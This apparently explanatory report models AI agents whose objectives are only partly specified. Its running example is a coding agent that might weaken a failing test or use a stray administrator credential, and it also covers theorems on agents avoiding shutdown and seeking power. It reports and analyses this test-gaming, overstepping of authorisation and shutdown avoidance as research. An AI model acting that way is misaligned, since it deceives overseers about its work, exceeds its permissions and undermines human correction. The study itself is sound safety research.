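# Stochastic models of agents with partly specified objectives, and what they can predict

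## Agents, objectives and three sources of uncertainty

A stochastic model of an agent gives probabilities for what the agent will do, while a deterministic model predicts a single action. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, trace the idea to the beginnings of game theory and to "fictitious play" (1951), in which each player predicts an opponent's next move from the frequencies of the opponent's past moves. The agents of interest today are mostly programs built on large language models, which act by writing text and commands, observing the result and writing more.

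The objective that a person gives an agent usually omits part of what that person wants, so several complete goals are consistent with it. These goals imply the same behaviour in the cases the designer had in mind but different behaviour in others, so anyone predicting what the agent will do has to work in probabilities.

This report uses one example throughout. A company instructs a software agent to make a failing build pass. A build is the automatic process that assembles a program and runs its tests. This one fails because a library that the code depends on has changed. The agent can repair the code to work with the new library. It can weaken the failing test, for instance by deleting the line that checks the result. Or it can use an administrator's credential, which someone left in a configuration file, to put the old library back on a server that other teams share. Nobody authorised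 the agent to use that credential, and the instruction contains nothing about authorisation.

Weakening the test is a realistic option. According to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), 23% of coding agents' commits (recorded changes to a program's code) added or modified test files, compared with 13% of other commits. That figure covers ordinary test-writing and does not measure tampering. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives more direct evidence, because its coding tasks are altered so that an agent can pass them only by cheating. The leading models of the time frequently cheated, and stronger models generally cheated more. These tasks have no honest solution, so the rates do not carry over to a build that the agent could repair. For the credential, the evidence comes from incidents in 2026 in which AI agents took consequential actions nobody had asked for.

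### States, actions, rewards and policies

The standard mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states (the situations that can arise), actions, transition probabilities (how likely each action is to lead from one state to another) and rewards. A reward function assigns a number to each state or action, and modellers use it to represent a goal. A policy is the rule, possibly random, that the agent uses to choose an action in each state. Attributing a reward function to an agent summarises what its behaviour favours, but the agent's program need not contain anything that corresponds to that function.

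The example has four states. The build is failing, or it passes because the code was repaired, a test was weakened, or the unauthorised change was made to the server. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attempt to repair the code succeeds with probability 0.6, weakening the test always works, and the credential works with probability 0.9. The table shows the average reward of a single attempt under three reward functions that all fit the instruction.

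| The agent gets a reward of 1 for | Repair the code | Weaken the test | Use the credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| any passing build | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| a passing build with the tests intact | 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 |
| a passing build with the tests intact and no unauthorised access | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that maximises the average reward of one attempt will weaken the test if the reward function rewards any passing build. If the tests must stay intact, it will use the credential. It will repair the code only if the reward function also covers authorisation.

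Agents usually get more than one attempt, and a maximising agent pursues the expected sum of rewards over the whole run, from the start of the task to its finish. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the usual refinement, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards and so favours quick success. In the middle row of the table, with a discount factor of 0.9 per attempt, an agent that keeps repairing until the build passes collects 0.6 / (1 − 0.4 × 0.9), or 0.94 on average. One that keeps trying the credential collects 0.9 / (1 − 0.1 × 0.9), or 0.99. Trying the credential still has the higher expected reward, but its lead has shrunk from 0.30 to 0.05. A perfect maximiser would act on a lead of any size, but an agent that chooses less exactly might well not, so a model must specify how closely behaviour follows reward.

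Once the policy is fixed, no decisions remain to be modelled, so the MDP becomes a Markov chain, a set of states with probabilities of moving between them. *A Tutorial Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes this point for both deterministic and random policies. Suppose that, whenever the build is failing, the agent repairs with probability 0.90, weakens the test with probability 0.09 and uses the credential with probability 0.01. After one attempt, the probability that the build passes is 0.90 × 0.6 = 0.54 by repair, 0.09 by a weakened test and 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 by the credential. The build is still failing with probability 0.361, which includes a 0.001 chance that the agent tried the credential and it did not work. Counting only the builds that passed by the credential would therefore miss a tenth of the unauthorised attempts.

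The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the current state and action. If the state is just "build failing", the assumption is doubtful, because an agent that has failed five times may act differently from one that has just started. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lets the policy depend on the entire history of observations, actions and rewards, since the agent does not see the true state of its environment directly. Murphy points out that one can always keep the Markov assumption by counting the past as part of the state, but this makes the model much larger. Albrecht and Stone note that if behaviour depends on the last n observations and each can take m values, there are up to mⁿ separate distributions to store. For ten observations with five possible values each, that is nearly ten million. Practical models therefore discard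 or compress much of the history, and their accuracy depends on how little the discarded part affects behaviour.

### Why the objective stays incomplete

The company could have fixed this one omission by adding "and stay within your authorisation", but the list of such omissions has no obvious end. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function with a contract. An order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at $200 looks complete, yet neither party means it to hold if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Economists and lawyers have long studied why people leave such gaps, and most of the reasons have a counterpart in AI.

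Designers specify objectives only partly for several reasons. They do not foresee every situation. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle a group of targets and never finish the race. Working out and writing down a rule for every contingency also takes effort, and at some point designers stop. Some things they want are hard to measure, or no known training method can convey them. Sometimes designers leave a gap on purpose, expecting to revise the objective when they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

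Stańczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, extend the argument to language models, whose developers often derive the reward from human judgements of sample answers. Those judgements are expensive to collect and cover a finite set of scenarios, and the people who make them may hold conflicting values. Explicit rules can also be incomplete. A requirement of "no harmful bias" doesn't specify what counts as harmful or as bias, which depends on the context. Similarly, "Stay within your authorisation" doesn't specify whether an agent may use a credential it finds in a file it is allowed to read.

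The argument so far is by analogy with human contracts, and both papers acknowledge a gap in the analogy. Human contracts work despite being incomplete because courts, customs and common sense supply the missing terms. A human contractor who came across the administrator's password would probably leave it alone even if no clause required it. A language model trained on human writing may have learned some of the same restraint. So the objective alone doesn't show whether an agent will exploit an omission.

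### Three places where chance enters

A prediction about the build agent can be uncertain because nobody knows which goal its behaviour follows, because it may act on that goal unreliably, or because the environment may respond in more than one way. Murphy writes the probability of a whole run as a product, which shows where two of these belong. Leaving out random rewards, and writing s for states, a for actions, π for the policy and P for the environment's transition probabilities, it is

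p(run) = p(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

The vertical bar means "given". Each π term represents uncertainty about the agent's choice, such as whether it tries the credential, and each P term represents uncertainty about the environment's response, such as whether the server accepts it. Boltzmann choice, the most common model of unreliable choice, makes better actions more likely but not certain.

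Uncertainty about the goal requires an extra step. Each candidate goal g has its own policy, so the modeller computes the product once for every goal and averages the results, weighting each by the probability of that goal:

p(run) = Σ P(g) × [the product above, with the policy for goal g]

P(g) is outside the bracket, so the goal is drawn once for the entire run, while the agent's choices are drawn again at every step. If the company starts a thousand runs of the same model and the goal is a property of that model, a single draw applies to all thousand.

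*Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (Dixon, 2026) uses a finer division than this three-way split. It breaks an agent's decisions into observations, beliefs, forecasts, actions and utility (the value of the result), so that a validator can test each stage separately. This distinguishes a case that the three-way split includes under choice, in which an agent means to stay within its authorisation but mistakes the administrator's credential for its own. From outside, this agent looks just like one that is indifferent to authorisation, but clearer labelling might correct its mistake and would do little to change the indifferent agent.

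Dixon also warns that the list of states may be flawed. In his case study of an agent that manages investments, a state labelled "Crisis" kept receiving high probability while markets were fairly calm. He suggests that the label was covering several kinds of uncertainty. Better calibration cannot fix a list that groups distinct situations under one label. A model of the build agent with only two states, "failing" and "passing", would have the same defect, since it could not distinguish a repaired program from a weakened test.

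### The same 1% risk, independent or shared

Suppose an evaluator reports a 1% probability of the unauthorised action per run, and the company plans 1,000 runs. That probability is compatible with two very different situations.

A 1% chance that a model takes an unauthorised action can describe two situations. In the first, each run has an independent 1% chance of the action, so the probability of at least one unauthorised action in 1,000 runs is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.996%. In the second, there is a 1% chance that the model always takes the action and a 99% chance that it never does. The 1% is then a degree of belief about which of these is true of the model.

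| Across 1,000 runs | Independent 1% chance in each run | 1% chance that the model always does it |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of unauthorised actions | 10 | 10 |
| Probability of none | 0.004% | 99% |
| Probability of 1,000 | effectively zero | 1% |
| Standard deviation (typical distance from the average) | 3.1 | 99.5 |

A company facing the independent risk should expect a handful of incidents and can budget for cleaning them up. With the shared risk, it will most likely see no incidents, and a plan for ten will be wrong whether or not the shared failure occurs.

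The two cases also differ in what testing can show. One clean run rules out a model that always uses the credential, whereas under the independent risk a hundred clean runs in a row would still have a probability of 37%. But a model might use the credential only when the configuration file contains one. If no test included such a file, any number of clean runs would leave that risk unchanged.

Most real cases probably lie between the two columns. For n runs with probability p each, and a correlation of ρ between any two runs, the variance of the count (the square of the standard deviation) is n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]. Setting ρ to 0 or 1 gives the two columns of the table. A correlation of just 0.01, which would be very hard to notice by comparing runs in pairs, raises the standard deviation from 3.1 to 10.4. Small shared causes can therefore greatly increase the standard deviation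 when there are many runs.

### What modellers usually assume

Independence is one of several assumptions behind models of this kind. Albrecht and Stone set out the main ones in their survey of how agents model other agents, and most of them apply equally to a person modelling an agent:

- Choices are deterministic or random. Deterministic models are easier to learn, but they leave no room for mistakes or deliberate variation.
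- Behaviour is fixed or changing. Early methods mostly took it as fixed. An agent that learns from its past attempts breaks that assumption, as does a developer who updates the model halfway through the thousand runs.
- The factors behind a decision are known or unknown. If the presence of a credential drives the agent's choice and the modeller never recorded it, the predictions can be very unreliable. The list of options raises the same problem: a modeller who thought only of repairing the code and weakening the test has given the credential a probability of zero.
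- Choices are independent or correlated. Albrecht and Stone mean the choices of different agents, which may share plans or communicate. The same question arises for separate runs of one model.
- Goals are common or conflicting. The same observed action can point to different intentions depending on which holds.
- The modeller sees everything or only part of it. A log that records whether the build passed, and not how, leaves the agent's actions to guesswork.

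In what Albrecht and Stone call type-based reasoning, the modeller starts with several known types of agent and updates the probability of each as the agent acts. This can work quickly if the list includes the true type or one close to it, but that is a further assumption. If it is false, the predictions can go wrong, and the modeller can't tell from the probabilities, because they add up to 1 over whatever types are listed. Suppose the list holds only a careful repairer and a habitual test-weakener, and the agent repairs the code in a hundred runs where no credential was in reach. The modeller will be almost certain that the agent is the careful repairer, and will use that belief to predict what it does in the first run where a credential is available.

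## Uncertainty about the goal: a distribution over reward functions

A type such as "careful repairer" describes how an agent has behaved so far, so it is little help in predicting the first run where a credential is available. A goal also implies how the agent would act in situations that nobody has observed. A predictor can therefore list the reward functions that fit the instruction, solve the MDP for each, and average the resulting action probabilities, weighting each goal by its probability.

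Suppose the predictor is unsure which of the three reward functions in the build example the agent has. It assigns probability 0.5 to the agent wanting any passing build, 0.3 to it also wanting the tests intact, and 0.2 to it wanting the tests intact and no unauthorised access. A perfect maximiser would weaken the test if it had the first goal, use the credential if it had the second, and repair the code if it had the third. The predictor therefore gives those actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

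In this calculation the agent has a definite goal and only the predictor is unsure of it. The agent might instead be unsure what the company wants. If it has the same beliefs and maximises average reward over a single attempt, repairing the code scores 0.6, because a repair earns reward under all three reward functions. Weakening the test scores 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5, and using the credential scores (0.5 + 0.3) × 0.9 = 0.72. This agent uses the credential every time, even though it believes there is only a 30% chance that the credential is the best way to serve the company. The forecast of credential use therefore rises from 30% to 100% when the agent, rather than the predictor, is unsure of the goal.

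### The stated reward as evidence of the intended one

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) derives the probabilities from the reward function that the designer wrote down, treating it as evidence about what she wants rather than a definition of it. A designer usually has a training environment in mind and chooses a reward function that leads to good behaviour there. Her choice is therefore much more informative about what she wants in the situations that environment contains than in others.

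In their model a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps a robot takes on grass. Write v for the stated weights, w for the intended ones, and φ(v) for the average feature totals of an agent that follows v in the training environment. Then w·φ(v) is what the behaviour produced by v is really worth to the designer. The designer makes a Boltzmann choice among the reward functions she could write: she picks v with probability proportional to exp(β w·φ(v)), where β measures how good she is at reward design. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible intention:

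P(w | v) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ(v)) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior probability that the intended weights are w. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ(v′)) over every reward function v′ that the designer could have written. Dividing by Z(w) stops w from looking probable merely because it scores all behaviour highly.

To apply the formula to the build example, suppose β is 5. The company is choosing between rewarding any passing build and rewarding a passing build with the tests intact. It tries both in an environment where the agent can weaken tests but has no credential. Rewarding any passing build makes the agent weaken the test, while the stricter reward makes it repair the code. If the company does not care about its tests, the weakened test is worth 1.0 to it and the repaired code 0.6, so it picks "any passing build" with probability 0.88. If it does care, the values are 0 and 0.6, and the probability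 falls to 0.05. A predictor who starts from even odds and sees the company pick "any passing build" should be 95% sure that the company does not care about the tests.

If the tests in the trial had been read-only, both reward functions would have led to a repair, so the company's choice between them would carry no information and the odds would stay even. Neither version of the trial contained a credential, so the choice doesn't show whether the company cares only about its tests or also about authorisation, and the prior odds between those two possibilities don't change.

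Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated grid world. The designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass, and the training maps contain only dirt, grass and targets. The test maps are 5% lava, which the designer never thought of. No path in training touches lava, so the lava feature total is zero whatever reward she writes. The lava weight therefore drops out of both the exponential and Z(w), and if the prior treats the weights as independent, the robot's distribution over the lava weight doesn't change.

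To avoid the lava, the robot needs a cautious decision rule as well as that uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note in the paper's appendix that maximising expected reward over a distribution of reward functions is the same as planning with their mean, so a robot whose average lava weight is harmless drives through lava. They instead had the robot draw sample reward functions from the posterior and choose the path with the best worst-case score. With this rule, the robot entered lava less often than one that took the stated reward literally, even when it had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first sorted the terrain into the three known kinds, since the classifier could label lava as a target.

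Under the cautious rule, a robot that avoids unfamiliar lava will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Its choices also depend on where the modeller sets the zero of the reward scale, which makes no difference to an agent that averages over the possible reward functions. The researchers compared several reference points and expected the right one to vary with the situation. They also simulated the designer, so the experiment does not show how well the model describes the mistakes people make when writing rewards.

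Those mistakes matter most when several stated rewards are combined. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each of several environments, and the robot multiplies the evidence from all of them. This assumes that the stated rewards are independent given the true reward. If the company picked "any passing build" in two trials where the agent could weaken tests, the 95% above would rise to 99.7%. But the company may have made the same oversight both times, in which case the second trial should raise the probability by less.

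The formula also describes what the designer wants, which may differ from what the agent pursues. It predicts behaviour only for an agent that reasons about its instructions in this way. An agent that takes the stated reward literally will weaken the test, no matter how sure the predictor is that the company would object.

### Reward sets without probabilities

A predictor may have no good basis for a prior over reward functions. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2012) use only a set of possible reward functions, defined for instance by an upper and a lower bound on each reward. A policy's regret under a reward function is the gap between its value and the value of the best policy under that same function. They choose the minimax-regret policy, which has the smallest worst-case regret over the set. If the true reward function is in the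 set, no other policy can beat this one by more than its worst-case regret.

Suppose an agent has two plans and considers two reward functions, the first with probability 0.9.

| | Score under reward 1 | Score under reward 2 | Average score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 0 | 9.0 | 6 |
| Plan B | 7 | 6 | 6.9 | 3 |

An agent that averages over the reward functions picks plan A, and would keep picking it until its belief in reward 1 fell below two thirds. An agent that minimises its largest possible regret picks plan B, because its regret would be at most 3, if reward 1 is the true one, while with plan A it could be 6. Even a predictor who knew the agent's beliefs exactly would need to know which rule it follows to predict its action.

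Regan and Boutilier's formulation also allows random policies. An agent that picks plan A with probability 1/3 and plan B with probability 2/3 has an expected regret of 2 under either reward function, which is lower than the worst-case regret of either plan alone. In the build example, judged on a single attempt, a regret-minimising agent that must choose one action repairs the code, with a worst-case regret of 0.4. If it may randomise, it can reduce this to 0.26 by repairing with probability 0.57, using the credential with probability 0.33 and weakening the test with probability 0.10. Allowing randomisation therefore raises the forecast for unauthorised access from zero to one run in three.

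Another cautious rule, maximin, picks the plan with the best worst-case score. It agrees with minimax regret in the table, but the two can differ. If plan A scored 10 under one reward function and 5 under the other, and plan B scored 6 under both, maximin would choose B because its worst score is higher. Minimax regret would choose A because it falls at most 1 point short of the better plan, while B can fall 4 points short. Regan and Boutilier prefer regret because maximin tends to be too conservative.

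Their experiments also show that a predictor may not need to fill in the whole objective. They used the regret calculation to choose yes-or-no questions for a simulated user, each about whether a particular reward exceeded a particular number. On random MDPs with 50 unknown rewards, the program found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. At that point, 68% of the original uncertainty about the rewards (measured by the total width of the intervals) remained, but it concerned states and actions that made no difference to the best policy. In a task of allocating computing resources, the program asked about only 12% of the rewards. Similarly, a predictor of the build agent probably doesn't need to know the reward for tidy formatting, though the reward for unauthorised access matters a great deal.

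### The power-seeking theorems

Even with almost no information about the goal, a predictor might notice that some actions serve more goals than others. Resources and survival, for example, help with a wide range of goals, so agents with very different goals might all pursue them. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves a version of it for MDPs.

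Suppose the build agent can report the failure and stop, which leads to one final state, or carry on and reach any one of three others: repaired code, a weakened test or a changed server. The agent stays in its final state permanently and cares only about its long-run average reward, so the route there does not matter. If the predictor draws the rewards of the four final states independently from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Carrying on is then optimal with probability 3/4.

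Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, the best value the agent could get from there, averaged over a distribution of reward functions. If the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, stopping gives an average of 1/2, and carrying on gives 3/4, the expected maximum of three draws. The action that leads to more power is usually more likely to be optimal, but not always. In one of their examples, an action leads to a state with power 3/4 but is optimal with probability 1/3, while its alternative leads to a state with power 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3.

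To avoid relying on one particular distribution, Turner and colleagues count the ways a reward function's values can be rearranged among the states. Suppose a reward function gives the four final states different rewards, say 10, 5, 3 and 0. The 24 ways to assign these numbers to the states make up the reward function's orbit. Stopping has the highest reward in 6 of them, and one of the other three states has it in 18. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favour an action, they mean that more members of each orbit favour it than oppose it. Their proof requires the larger set of options to contain a copy of the smaller one, with only the names of the states changed. They show that many environments in which someone can shut the agent down meet this condition, because shutdown is a single final state and staying on leaves others within reach.

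The theorem covers only perfectly optimal agents in a finite environment that they can observe completely, and no real agent fits that description. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirement of optimality. It covers any procedure that takes parameters, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. The procedure is retargetable if rearranging the parameters can switch its choice from one set of outcomes to another. In the small case, any assignment of rewards that makes the agent stop can be turned into three that make it carry on, by swapping the reward for stopping with the reward of each other final state. No two starting assignments lead to the same new one, so at least three times as many assignments make the agent carry on as make it stop.

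This covers many imperfect agents. For example, an agent that picks a final state at random carries on with probability 3/4 whatever its rewards. The result does not cover an agent that always stops, since no rearrangement of the rewards changes what it does, or an agent too weak to reach the other outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of DQN, an early deep-learning method, which never got out of the first room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* under any reward built from the items the player collects. They conjecture that better training methods will be more retargetable, because such methods are designed so that a developer can direct them at many different tasks.

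The conclusion also depends on whether the agent values final outcomes or individual moves. Suppose the agent in that game has five possible moves and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If it values final outcomes, most reward functions favour climbing down, because staying alive lets it reach more outcomes. If it values the moves themselves, four times as many reward functions favour one of the other moves as favour climbing down, so most such agents die. Training that rewards each step of an agent's work could produce an agent closer to the second kind.

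### Agents that have been through training

Training selects for goals that do well on the training tasks, so an agent's goal is not a random draw from all possible reward functions. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) ask whether the theorem still holds under this selection. They define the training-compatible goal set as the reward functions for which the trained agent's behaviour was optimal in every state it visited during training. Their example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's goal could have been either to get the coin or to reach the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

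Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation where it can choose to shut down and cannot return to any training state. Training did not constrain the rewards of the new states, so rearranging those rewards always produces another training-compatible goal. The retargeting argument therefore applies again, and the agent avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals. Here n is the number of states the agent can keep returning to and visits more than once in expectation, after discounting. With three such states the share is at least 3/4, and with 99 it is at least 99%.

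The discount factor affects n considerably. If the factor is 0.9, a state that the agent reaches at step 30 and then never leaves has a discounted visit count of 0.47, so the state does not count towards n. With a factor of 0.99, the visit count is 75. Patient agents therefore have more reasons to avoid shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no reward is negative. If the agent received a negative reward at every step until shutdown, the best policy would be to shut down at once.

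The most doubtful assumption is that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set. The argument needs only a weaker assumption, that swapping the rewards of unvisited states leaves a goal's probability unchanged, but CoinRun suggests that training violates even this. An agent with shuffled rewards in new levels would have no particular reason to run to the end. The real agent did run there, carrying over a regularity from training. A language model may likewise carry over what it has learned from human writing about how people treat other people's passwords. Krakovna and Kramar list the random draw among the simplifications they would like others to relax.

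### How far the result depends on the prior

The 3/4 in the small case came from drawing all the rewards independently from one distribution, and other priors give other answers. Suppose the three rewards for carrying on are still uniform between 0 and 1, but the developers have trained the agent to value stopping with an honest report of failure at 0.9. Stopping is then optimal whenever the other three rewards are all below 0.9, which has probability 0.9³, or about 73%, up from 25% in the original case.

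The probability of carrying on also depends on how the rewards are correlated and how the modeller lists the states. If the agent values all passing builds equally, however they came about, the three states share a single reward and the probability falls to 1/2. If the modeller instead treats a report to the programmer and a report to the security team as separate states, there are two final states for reporting and three for carrying on, so the same independent draws give a probability of 3/5.

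Turner and colleagues acknowledge that what optimal policies tend to do seems to depend on one's prior beliefs, and that counting orbit members treats each as equally likely, although designers may be more likely to specify some than others. They reply that a designer who tries to write a good reward function may still find it hard to specify one of the exceptions that do not favour seeking power. This worry is reasonable, but it concerns designers and training methods, and a theorem about permutations cannot show how likely it is.

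Turner and Tadepalli point out that a capable training method does not necessarily produce an agent best understood as maximising its training reward. The reward changes the agent's behaviour during training, and what the agent does elsewhere depends on how those changes generalise. To turn a count of reward functions into a forecast, we would need to know how often training produces each kind of agent. So far, the evidence on that comes from experiments on particular systems.

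### Objections from philosophers, and a reply

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are a random sample from all possible desires. He counts an action as convergent if the agent picks it from a menu of n actions with a probability above 1/n. He finds that rational choice biases the agent towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires and choosing actions that give it more choices later. He finds no such bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources.

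The bias towards more choices resembles the result of Turner and colleagues, so much of the disagreement is about interpretation. Gallow denies that having more choices later is the same as having power in any ordinary sense. He also distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what it is rational to pursue. He writes that being a billionaire would help him with his own aims, but that he is not going to try to become one because of the time it would take and the likelihood of failure. Similarly, an agent that only wants to bring someone milk as soon as possible would waste time by gathering resources first. For the build agent, whether the credential is worth using depends on the chance of failure, the delay and anything else the agent cares about.

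Other philosophers have gone further. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) raises five challenges to the leading theorems. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes one of the biases that Gallow accepts, arguing that an agent can be rational about means without preserving its goals.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly answers Gallow and Thorstad. He agrees that the earlier theorems rest on narrow assumptions, such as that the agent's goal is a discounted sum of rewards. His framework allows any ranking of final outcomes and any finite decision tree, though it still assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, he requires a prior that treats all outcomes alike and rules out no utility function. He concludes that power is a convergent goal under these conditions,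 and that the traditional claim therefore contains some truth.

He also proves a result that limits its use. Without information about the agent's goals, a predictor cannot always rank the options by how much power they give. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option is a free choice between two of them. The other is a gamble, with a 30% chance of a free choice among all ten and a 70% chance of a fixed outcome that is not one of the two. If the agent values one outcome, chosen uniformly at random, at 1 and the rest at 0, the free choice is worth 0.20 on average and the gamble 0.37. If it instead values five outcomes, chosen the same way, at 1 each, the averages are 0.78 and 0.65. The ranking reverses even though both priors are symmetric across the ten outcomes.

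The ranking becomes clearer as an option approaches absolute power. An option that lets the agent bring about any outcome it likes is at least as good as every alternative, whatever the agent wants. Tarsney therefore thinks convergence is more predictive for agents with a real prospect of absolute or near-absolute power. The argument for catastrophe also needs the premise that developers cannot be confident they have trained the tendency out. Tarsney does not defend the whole argument, and he thinks it is unclear whether that will be difficult.

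The build agent has no such prospect. An administrator's credential on one shared server gives it access to a few more outcomes, at some risk, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the agent's reward function. A prior that treats all outcomes alike is little help in predicting the agent's choice. It also ignores what the company knows, such as how the developers trained the model and what it did in earlier runs.

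## Uncertainty about the choice: noisily rational agents

Even a predictor who knew the build agent's reward function would still need to know how reliably the agent acts on it. Under Boltzmann choice, if option i has value vᵢ, the agent picks it with probability

P(i) = exp(β vᵢ) / Σ exp(β vⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the options and β, the rationality parameter, is zero or more.

Suppose the agent values repairing the code at 1.0, weakening the test at 0.8 and using the credential at 0.2, taking into account everything it cares about. With β at 10, the exponentials are in the ratio 1 to 0.135 to 0.00034. Dividing each term of the ratio by their sum, 1.136, gives the probabilities in the third row of the table.

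| β | Repair the code | Weaken the test | Use the credential | Average credential uses in a million runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 333,000 |
| 5 | 72% | 27% | 1.3% | 13,000 |
| 10 | 88% | 12% | 0.03% | 300 |
| 20 | 98% | 1.8% | 0.00001% | 0.1 |

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes β as ranging from zero, where the agent chooses completely at random, to infinity, where it maximises perfectly. β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the values, because the choice probabilities depend on β multiplied by the differences between values. If the modeller scored the three options at 10, 8 and 2 and divided β by ten, every probability would stay the same. A β estimated on one task therefore can't be applied to another with a different scale.

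A higher β also makes an agent better at pursuing whatever it values, which may be the wrong thing. The earlier reward function, which covers passing builds and intact tests but not authorisation, gives 0.9 for using the credential, 0.6 for a repair and 0 for a weakened test. An agent with this reward function uses the credential in 33% of runs when β is 0, 81% when it is 5 and 99.8% when it is 20.

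### Where the rule comes from

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed an axiom in 1959 that relates the probability of choosing an option from a small set to the probability of choosing it from a larger one. *LESS is More* (2020), a paper on predicting human behaviour for robotics, explains how this axiom leads to the formula above. The axiom implies that every option has some desirability, and that the probability of choosing an option is its share of the total desirability of all the options. If desirability is an exponential function of reward, this gives the formula. Roboticists call it the Boltzmann model when the options are whole sequences of actions.

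Random utility models give a similar result but assume that the agent maximises, with a random error shifting the value of each option every time it chooses. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a longer right tail), the choice probabilities are exactly those of the Boltzmann rule. Game theorists call the same formula quantal response and use it to model players who respond noisily to other players whose choices are also noisy.

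*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a third derivation, which starts from much less information. The modeller knows only that the choices fall short of the best option by some limited amount, ε, on average. Many distributions satisfy that condition, so the modeller picks the one with the highest entropy, which spreads the probability as evenly as the condition allows and so adds no further assumptions. To find it, the modeller maximises −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ while holding the average value Σ pᵢvᵢ fixed and requiring the probabilities to sum to 1. At the maximum, log pᵢ equals βvᵢ plus a constant, which is the Boltzmann rule again. A larger ε gives a lower β. In the build example, an average shortfall of 0.064 corresponds to a β of 5, and 0.0036 to a β of 20.

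This justifies the rule as a way to fill in what the modeller doesn't know, but it isn't evidence about the agent. An agent that weakens the test in 32% of runs and never uses the credential also has an average shortfall of 0.064, as does one that uses the credential in 8% of runs and never weakens the test. Maximum entropy predicts that the agent uses the credential in 1.3% of runs, but average performance alone is consistent with any rate from zero to 8%.

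### Predicting a rare choice from common ones

A company would normally estimate β from the choices it sees often. Suppose it sees 88 repairs, 12 weakened tests and no use of the credential in 100 runs. Given the assumed values, the ratio of repairs to weakened tests implies a β of about 10, and the formula then gives a 0.03% probability that the agent uses the credential.

This forecast is very sensitive to the count of weakened tests. The credential's value is 0.8 below that of a repair, four times the gap for a weakened test, so under the rule the odds of the credential against a repair are the fourth power of the odds of a weakened test against a repair. With only 100 runs, the true rate of weakening could easily be anywhere from 6% to 18%. Across that range, β falls from 13.8 to 7.6 and the predicted probability of the credential rises from 0.0016% to 0.19%, a 120-fold difference.

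More runs would narrow the range but not test the assumed values. If the agent valued the credential at 0.4 instead of 0.2, the probability of choosing it at a β of 10 would be 0.22%, about seven times as high, but the company would see almost the same mix of repairs and weakened tests.

The exponential form is also an assumption. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses normally distributed errors instead, so the probability of preferring one option to another follows the normal cumulative distribution. Suppose a modeller fits both forms to an agent that picks weakening over repair 12% of the time when those are its only options. If the agent then chooses between a repair and the credential, the Boltzmann rule gives the credential a probability of 0.034%, while the model with normal errors gives it 0.00012%, nearly 280 times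 less. The paper also describes agents that cannot rank two options whose values differ by less than some limit. With a limit of 0.3, such an agent could not rank a repair against a weakened test, but it would always reject the credential. All three models could seem like reasonable descriptions of the common choices.

A single β may not describe even one agent. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's comparisons of their outputs. The paper notes that standard methods use one fixed β for the overall noisiness of the feedback, and proposes varying β so that more reliable comparisons count for more. A build agent could similarly be careful on short tasks and erratic on long ones. When researchers use the rule in reverse, to infer rewards from behaviour, *The Effect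 of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) finds that setting β too high is particularly harmful. A forecaster who sets β too high will underestimate how often the agent takes actions it is supposed to rank low.

The agent may also be wrong about the values. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that Boltzmann rationality models a failure to optimise and does not by itself describe learning or exploration. The paper therefore pairs the rule with an agent that acts on its current estimate of each reward. It assumes the total error in those estimates over T steps grows more slowly than T, so the average error shrinks towards zero. For example, if the total grew like the square root of T, an average error of 0.1 after 100 steps would fall to 0.01 after 10,000.

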